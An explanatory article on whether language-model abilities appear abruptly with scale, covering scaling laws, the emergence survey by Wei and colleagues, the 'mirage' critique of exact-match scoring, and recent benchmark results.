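# Whether AI capabilities appear abruptly with scale, and why simple methods that are optimal on stylised problems fall short on complex ones

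## What is meant by scale, capability and threshold

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that learns to predict how a text continues. Since about 2020 developers have built larger and larger networks, and the average quality of the predictions has improved smoothly with size. But scores on some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, have stayed low through several sizes of model and then risen steeply. Researchers disagree about whether these rises reflect a real change in what the network can do or result from how testers score the tasks.

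The second question, why simple methods that are optimal on stylised problems fall short on complex ones, is older than language models. On some textbook problems, a rule with a few adjustable parameters is provably the best possible, so adding more cannot help. In rich environments, good performance seems to require very many parameters, and people who argue this often point to the brains of different species. Both questions concern capacity, which is how much a network of a given size can store and compute, relative to how much the task demands. A small network may already get the highest possible score on an easy task while still getting the lowest on a hard one.

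### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A *parameter* is an adjustable number in a network, and training sets its value. Its rough counterpart in a brain is a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better.

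*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, that gives

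$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the network reads at once, but this is a small share of the total in large models. The AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. The estimate for its training, for example, is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Scale* can mean parameters, data or compute, and two models can match on one of these but differ on the others. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, yet Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put its compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as Chinchilla's. The two models are therefore close together on the horizontal axis when scores are plotted against compute, but a factor of four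 apart when scores are plotted against parameters.

### How loss falls with scale

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data, loss follows

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. This is slow going: on the same formula, halving the loss through size alone takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The corresponding exponents are 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Most accounts start the story with this work, though Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also credit an earlier paper by Hestness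 and colleagues from 2017.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. Only the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks by power laws, one for model size and one for data.

The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, refitted the curve and got a clearly better match. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is

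$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

The formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and about 2.00 for Gopher. Chinchilla is the smaller model, but its predicted loss is lower for the same compute because it was trained on more data. In practice, the corrected fit implies using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this ratio barely changes across three ways of counting the original models' parameters, even though the counts differ by up to 15%.

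These curves are smooth, but they describe an average over all tokens. Sums of three-digit numbers make up a tiny share of the text, so the average would be almost the same whether a network got much better at them or no better. The loss formula therefore doesn't predict how the score on a single task will change.

### Midpoint and width

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines a capability, for measurement purposes, as the average result of a scoring rule over a stated set of questions, for a stated sequence of models. Changing the rule, the questions or the models can change the shape of the curve of score against scale.

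A *threshold* is the narrow range of scale in which a score leaves its floor and rises steeply. To say how narrow, one can fit a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, to the score $S$ against the logarithm of compute:

$$S = S_0 + \frac{S_1 - S_0}{1 + e^{-(\log_{10} C - m)/s}}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the floor (25% for guessing among four answers, zero for writing out the answer to a sum) and $S_1$ is the ceiling. The *midpoint* $m$ is the compute at which the score is halfway between them. The *width*, 4.4 times $s$, is the number of tenfold increases in compute needed to raise the score from 10% to 90% of the way from floor to ceiling. A width of four means the score improves slowly over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, while a width near zero means it rises almost in a step.

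*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), for example, cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. These are sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the compute of the larger two as 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A logistic curve through the points for these two models, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, has its midpoint near 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and a width of 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is a twentyfold increase in compute.

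That number is not very reliable, because a curve with two unknowns can always be made to fit two points. The smallest model falls a little below the curve, at 1% where the curve gives about 3%. There are also no models in the 13-fold gap between the larger two, so a sudden step anywhere in that gap would fit the data as well as the gradual S-curve does. In general, nobody can measure a width much smaller than the spacing between the models they trained, and the largest models are few and far apart.

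### Four things that "abrupt" can mean

In the strictest sense, an abrupt change is a discontinuity, a jump with no values in between, however finely one samples. Experiments on network size cannot establish one, because parameter counts are whole numbers and nobody trains a network of every size. Discontinuities do occur in mathematical limits. Suppose each of $n$ voters is independently right with probability $p$. For any fixed $n$, the chance that the majority is right rises smoothly with $p$. As $n$ grows, most of the rise happens in a narrower range around $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.55$, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority among 10,001 is right almost always. With infinitely many voters, the curve is a step. Zhao proposes studying emergence in language models in the same way, as a sharp limit that smooth finite curves approach, and estimating how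 fast the width of the rise shrinks.

Most people who call a rise in score abrupt mean only that it is steep but continuous. The addition curve may be an example. If the fit is right, a version of GPT-3 with 40 billion parameters would have scored about 31%, well above the floor and well below the ceiling. Training that model would have settled whether the curve passes through intermediate scores.

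Whether a capability surprises forecasters is a separate question from how steeply it rises with scale. Given a single worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody had foreseen that scaling up the existing design would be enough, but that surprise is little evidence of how steep the curve is. Forecasts can also improve while the curves stay the same. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes forecasting contests in which researchers in 2021 badly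 underestimated the language-model scores of 2022, but came much closer a year later.

The last sense concerns a change inside the network, which may start to do the task by a different method. Krakauer and colleagues point to work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. As such networks grow, their error on new data can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. Guth and Ménard report that the statistics of the weights (the parameters on the connections) change in kind at the peak in error. Before the peak, the variation among the weights falls exponentially from one direction to the next, so a few directions dominate. After it, the variation falls as a power law, with no characteristic scale. One can see this reorganisation without looking at any test score. The evidence is thin, because Krakauer and colleagues cite the work as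 still in preparation.

The four properties can occur separately. A network might switch methods while its score rises slowly, or its score might rise sharply because its existing method now works often enough.

### Jumps between models and jumps within one training run

Each point in the graphs of Wei and colleagues is a separate, fully trained model, and the horizontal axis orders the models from small to large. A different kind of experiment follows a single network as it trains. Its score can also stay flat and then rise sharply, as in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but only much later gets new ones right.

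Growth across models and growth along a training run are not interchangeable, although both increase $6ND$, the first through $N$ and the second through $D$. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, on a schedule that ends with the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a network stopped partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for that amount of data. A snapshot taken 10 billion tokens into a longer run is thus a poor substitute for a model whose schedule was planned for 10 billion tokens.

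Comparisons between finished models are also hard to interpret, because developers use different data and designs. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests, on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near it. The number of parameters a task needs therefore depends on how the network is built and trained, so a midpoint applies only to a particular task and family of models.

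### Two definitions of emergence

Much of the debate about sudden abilities uses the word *emergence*, which came from the study of complex systems. There it refers to behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from the parts, as with ant colonies and market prices. CSET observes that everything a neural network learns is emergent in this older sense, because nobody writes its abilities in by hand.

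Wei and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it. Read literally, this definition also covers slow improvement, and it doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly or surprisingly. But they plainly intend both, because they describe scores that stay near chance up to a critical threshold and are well above chance after it, and they say that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the rise. Other writers have adopted the intended meaning, and suddenness is part of the definition in both *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of around 100 papers, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

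Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, think this leaves out the useful part of the idea. They call a property emergent when a system has reorganised so that a new, more compact description is enough to predict its behaviour. This change need not be sudden. For example, a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough to predict how water flows, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule.

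For a language model, the demand is that the network form compact internal variables that do the work of the task, and that researchers find them there. The paper lists five signs and expects at least some of them:

- a new organisation that appears as generic components multiply
- a rapid transition between two organisations
- compressed internal representations that the system puts to use
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
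- competence that carries over to different tasks

A jump in score alone does not count as emergence. For example, a computer program may fail until its author adds the final control loop, and then work perfectly.

| Case | Wei and colleagues | Krakauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at chance in small models, far above it in large ones | Emergent | Undecided until someone examines the network |
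| Gradual improvement while a compact internal model forms | Not emergent in the intended sense | Emergent |
| OthelloGPT, a network that learned legal moves in the board game Othello from move lists | Outside the definition, which compares sizes | Possible, not certain |
| Double descent | Outside the definition, which concerns abilities | Not emergent, since simple regression shows it too |

The Othello case shows how hard the stricter standard is to meet. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, which looks like the compact description that the definition requires. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

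Their definition usefully separates a network that has found a general rule from one that has accumulated special cases, but it is hard to apply. It requires "at least some" of five signs, so two researchers could reach different verdicts on the same network, and the paper gives no numerical threshold for compactness. Because so little is known about the insides of large models, nearly every reported ability counts as unproven under this definition, though not as disproven. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, takes the opposite view and credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea concrete and rigorous. That credit is generous, because their definition, read literally, would cover almost any improvement. With a stated midpoint and width added, though, it can be tested against published scores. It is also the definition that bears on whether abilities arrive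 suddenly, while the stricter one concerns what has changed in the network when they do.

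## The observed jumps in language models

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The best-known jump is in three-digit addition. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. They trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. For each of ten kinds of arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems, put solved examples before each question, and counted only exact answers as correct.

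Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made this result the leading example of an abrupt capability. The two largest versions got the 8% and 80% mentioned earlier, and every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1%. (The score of 1% "at 6 billion" in later accounts is a loose reading of this, since GPT-3 has no version of that size. The nearest have 2.7 and 6.7 billion.)

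The model size needed for arithmetic depended on the length of the numbers. The 13-billion-parameter version solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and under 10% of the other arithmetic problems. The 175-billion-parameter version solved all the two-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they could have missed some. But the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

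The graph looks more dramatic than the numbers because its horizontal axis is logarithmic. Between the two largest versions, the number of parameters increases 13-fold and the score tenfold, so the score grows slightly less than in proportion to size. On a linear axis, that increase would not look sudden.

The scores of the same eight networks did not jump on every task. On most of the word-unscrambling tasks, scores rose smoothly with size, and none of the networks could reverse the letters of a word. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, all but the largest network stayed at chance (33%).

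Ganguli and colleagues give two further examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write short programs, the success rate rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is the weakest of the three examples, because the score only about doubled when the size doubled, and the largest model still failed on most problems.

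### The survey by Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues collected published results like these, mainly for GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. For each ability, they recorded the first model in a family that scored clearly above chance, and its training compute. The table below gives some of their entries and adds the next smaller model in the same family.

| Ability | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model | Gap in parameters |
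|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4 billion | 5-fold |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion | 2-fold |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 13-fold |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 13-fold |
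| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion | 39-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion | 9-fold |

The table gives the compute at which a score first rises above the floor, which can be well below the compute at the midpoint of the rise. For three-digit addition, it gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, where GPT-3 still got 92% of the sums wrong. The midpoint estimated earlier was about five times higher.

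The survey also covers ways of prompting or training a model, which Wei and colleagues call emergent if they bring no benefit until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on school mathematics problems only from about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions (further training on tasks phrased as requests) reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. But fine-tuning a model to write down its intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Across the survey, the thresholds span a factor of nearly 30,000 in compute.

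### How the list reached 137

Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* extended the survey into a list that people often cite as evidence that jumps are common. The list contains 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 prompting or training strategies.

Two of the survey's co-authors chose its BIG-Bench entries by looking at the curves for all 210 tasks and picking those that fitted the survey's definition of emergence. About a third of the tasks (67) were emergent, slightly fewer (58) improved smoothly, and no model beat chance on another 45. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions, for instance because scores didn't follow model size or there were too few questions. These proportions are more informative than the total of 137, because BIG-Bench's contributors had not chosen its tasks for their jumps.

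The labels don't always reflect scale. Wei lists three tasks as emerging with the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the smallest in the survey. With no smaller PaLM for comparison, the label must mean that this model succeeded where models from other families had failed, including GPT-3, which has over 20 times as many parameters. The 62-billion PaLM did better than larger models from other families on another 14 tasks, mentioned earlier. For these 17 tasks, a quarter of the BIG-Bench total, the first model to succeed was smaller than some that had failed, which is evidence about how Google trained PaLM more than of a threshold in size.

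The MMLU entries may not be independent. All 51 are based on results from Chinchilla, and 44 of them on a comparison of its versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which differ 66-fold in compute. Every subject also uses the same multiple-choice format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in that format. If they are right, many of the 44 abilities could be one ability counted many times.

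Studies also disagree on which kinds of task show jumps. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-Bench's 450 contributors, reports the project's finding that performance improved gradually on tasks that rely on knowledge or memory, but tended to jump on tasks with several steps or with scores sensitive to small errors. Wei and colleagues grouped the tasks by keyword and found no clear trend. Analogical reasoning, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of jumps, and arithmetic and mathematics had low shares.

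The low share for arithmetic is odd, given that the best-known jump is in addition, but the individual tasks suggest a reason. Several versions of "simple arithmetic" are classed as smooth and "modified arithmetic" as emergent, while no model could do "multistep arithmetic". We would expect this pattern if harder versions of a task need larger models, because the same set of models would then cover a different part of the curve for each version.

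### Measuring how sharp a jump is

The BIG-Bench team proposed two formulas that replace judging the curves by eye. Order the models from smallest to largest and call their scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $I$ be the difference between the highest and lowest score, with a minus sign if the highest comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

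If six models score 0, 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80%, every step is 16 points, so both measures equal 5. If they instead score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 80%, the total rise is the same, but the median step is only 1 point, so breakthroughness rises to 80. The last step of 76 points dominates the mean, so linearity falls to about 2.4.

Breakthroughness depends heavily on small differences between the lowest scores. If the scores were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 80%, it would be half as large, at 40, although the final jump is almost the same size. A little noise in the weakest models' scores can therefore change a task's ranking. The formulas also use only the order of the models by size, so a 13-fold increase in size counts the same as a doubling.

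*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applies this distinction to 12 tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern. It plots their scores against perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1), accuracy rose steeply on the breakthrough tasks, while on the linear tasks it rose gradually. The shapes differ partly because of how the researchers picked the tasks. Their more useful finding is that, on 74 BIG-Bench tasks, models of different sizes had similar accuracy when they had similar perplexity. These scores therefore seem to depend more on how well a model predicts text than on how many parameters it has.

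*Phase-Transitional Scaling* makes a stronger claim about shape. Its abstract, on the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes that certain abilities appear through phase transitions, like water freezing, and that an S-curve with a threshold and a sharpness describes them. It reports that:

- the S-curve form held in 47 of 48 comparisons, over 12 capabilities
- the complexity of the data accounted for 89% of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics for 76% of the variation in sharpness
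- the S-curve predicted unseen results four times as accurately as a power law

The abstract doesn't say whether the paper appeared at the main NeurIPS conference or at a workshop. The two have different levels of review, so this alone is reason to treat the results with caution.

The 47 out of 48 result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any score with a floor and a ceiling will roughly follow an S-curve if the models cover the whole range, and a plain power law doesn't level off at a ceiling, so the comparison favours the S-curve from the start. An S-curve can also rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) favours the idea of phase transitions but acknowledges that an S-curve in task scores doesn't establish one, and looks for changes inside the network instead. The better test in the abstract is predicting unseen results. It would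 be convincing if the curve, fitted only to models still near the floor, gave the right midpoint and width for larger ones.

### What so few models can show

GPT-3 has eight sizes and LaMDA has thirteen, but in the survey Gopher and Chinchilla have four each and PaLM has three. The largest model in a family is often much larger than the next, and this alone can make steady progress look like a jump. If a task's score rose by the same amount with every doubling of parameters, over a third of GPT-3's total gain would still come in the last step, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. For Gopher, whose last step is from 7.1 to 280 billion, it would be over half. But on three-digit addition, GPT-3 made 90% of its gain in the last step, so the spacing doesn't explain the whole jump.

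Models within a family can also differ in how much data they were trained on. Google trained the LaMDA models with 29, 69 and 137 billion parameters on 132, 292 and 674 billion tokens respectively. The step from 69 to 137 billion parameters doubles the size but multiplies the compute by 4.6, so a jump there could come from the extra data. GPT-3 is a cleaner test because all its versions were trained on the same number of tokens. Nearly everything can differ between families. On the same BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3's accuracy rose from near zero at 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and LaMDA's at 10²³.

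Some of the tests are small. One of the 67 emergent tasks, on logical arguments, has 32 questions. If a model's true score is 50%, the standard error on 32 questions is about 9 percentage points, so two equally able models could easily score 10 points apart.

Most published curves also use only one training run per model size, and a second run might look different. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. Some series of runs produced a smooth curve and others produced a jump.

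In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps disappear under a different scoring rule.

The survey is good evidence that some scores stay low across several model sizes and are much higher in the largest model. It does little to show how narrow the rise is, because there are large gaps between the sizes. It also cannot be used to estimate how common jumps are outside BIG-Bench, since the entries from elsewhere were included because they jumped.

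### Thresholds that moved to smaller models

Smaller networks now do sums that only the largest GPT-3 could do in 2020. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tests models that have had no special arithmetic training or instruction fine-tuning. On simple additions, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 100% right, OLMo 2 with 7 billion got 99%, and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion got 98.5%. The problems differ from the ones OpenAI used, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got only about half of its two-digit additions right, and the different problems probably don't explain such a large gap.

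The main change is the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens and the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 7B on about 4 trillion, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The $6ND$ estimate gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, over twice the compute of the largest GPT-3, and about 1.7 × 10²³ for OLMo 2, a little over half. So the number of parameters needed for addition has fallen by a factor of 20 or more, but these results show only a modest fall in compute. The compute needed may well have fallen further, because networks that score 99% or 100% are probably past the threshold, but confirming this would require tests of smaller or less trained models.

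Data quality and design have also changed. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM did well with fewer parameters because its training text had more code and more languages, and because it split numbers into single digits. Splitting numbers can't be essential for addition, since Llama 3 and OLMo 2 can add even though they have tokens for groups of digits, such as "147".

Further training after the main run can also lower a threshold. In the first experiments, fine-tuning on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues note that another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human ratings to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones across a broad range of uses.

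Zhao and colleagues varied the training data while keeping the model's size fixed. They reset some of the upper layers of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, at random and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they failed to give one of the permitted answers. When it was over 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so reliably with 10%. More examples of the task therefore had much the same effect as a larger network. The networks mostly learned the answer format, though, since many still scored about as well as guessing.

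### Recent benchmarks and product releases

In 2026 the most striking rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March was 0.50%, as rescored in April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages its record of past moves.

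Broader measures rose much more steadily over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is close to that rate. A steep rise on one test hardly shows in a combined score, just as a steep rise in addition accuracy hardly shows in the loss.

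The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how fast a test can go from nearly unsolved to mostly solved, but they don't show a threshold in scale. The scores are ordered by date, and the sizes of these commercial models are not public. The models also come from different companies, which change the data, design and training methods between releases. Once a test is public, developers can train for similar problems. The harness also makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the record of past moves.

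A model's scores can also jump with no change in its size if it reasons more before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tests commercial and open models on arithmetic, and counts an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits are correct. GPT-5 got 14.2% of the multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Its score on division rose from 6.6% to 91.4%. If the two settings had been released as successive models, a graph of scores by release date would have shown a jump as steep as GPT-3's in addition.

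A controlled test of scale would keep the data, design, training method, prompt and reasoning budget the same, and train several copies at each of many closely spaced sizes. Nobody has published such a test at the size of today's leading models, where a single training run is very expensive. GPT-3's eight versions, which were all trained on the same number of tokens, come closer to this test than any series of recent products.

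## How the choice of measure can create or hide a jump

The test behind GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that such all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump even when the network improves smoothly. They think it accounts for many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent.

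### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

Suppose that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability $p$ that the model gives to the right token then rises smoothly too. An exact-match test counts an answer of $L$ tokens only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully right answer is $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

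| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose an answer has $L = 10$ tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49. The average number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls linearly as $p$ rises, so a graph of wrong tokens for the same answers would show no jump.

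Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the right option its highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. If a model gives the two options nearly equal probabilities on many questions, a small gain for the right options can change many answers from wrong to right.

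The $p^L$ argument explains why the curve bends, but it does less to explain why the rise is so narrow. If the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the exact-match score is

$$S(N) = e^{-L(c/N)^{a}},$$

where $c$ and $a$ are constants. On a logarithmic axis, a larger $L$ moves this curve to the right without changing its shape. Longer answers therefore need larger models, but the rise is no steeper when it comes. Its width is $1.34/a$ orders of magnitude.

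A sum has only one right answer, so the loss on it can fall to zero. The natural exponent to try is therefore 0.348, which in the corrected Chinchilla formula describes how the reducible part of the loss falls with model size. That gives a width of almost four orders of magnitude, but GPT-3's scores of 8% and 80% imply an exponent of about 0.93 and a width of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Exact-match scoring hid the early part of the improvement, but on this formula the loss on the digits of a sum must also have fallen much faster than the average loss on text.

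Token errors are also not independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, and the more the errors cluster, the less of a jump this argument can explain. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has an 80% chance per token on the other half. Its average accuracy per token is 90%, but it gets 55% of ten-token answers fully right, rather than the 35% expected if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the tokens of an answer are either all right or all wrong, the exact-match score equals $p$ and the scoring rule adds no steepness.

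### Rescoring old results and making new jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped. Under token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, the models improved steadily with size. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^L$ predicts, so treating token errors as independent may be a tolerable approximation for arithmetic.

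But four models are too few to show whether a curve is smooth or abrupt, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Edit distance also rewards things other than adding. A model that can guess the rough size of a sum will often get the first digit right, and so score better than one that writes nonsense, even though neither can add. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects that switching to a smoother score doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is the score people usually care about.

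For their second test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used published results on BIG-Bench. If the jumps came from the networks, they should appear under every reasonable scoring rule. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred rules. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities in Wei's list appeared under one of two rules, multiple-choice grade or exact match. When they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

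The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two rules. If most do, most of the jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. The LaMDA result is better evidence because the tasks and models stay the same and only the scoring changes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also warn that, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, some jumps may be due to chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but the product is 88,000.)

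Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff stayed low and then rose sharply. They got a similar curve from networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for several correct answers in a row. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language task. The three researchers explicitly leave open the possibility that language models have some real emergent abilities.

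### Success rates too small to see

The formula $p^L$ never gives exactly zero, but small models often score zero on real tests, partly because the tests have too few questions. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Such a model would usually get at least one answer right on OpenAI's 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic, but it would almost always score zero on a BIG-Bench task with 32 questions. On a task that small, a model could improve tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and still appear to have made no progress. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, all four GPT-3 models scored above zero, and accuracy improved smoothly with size.

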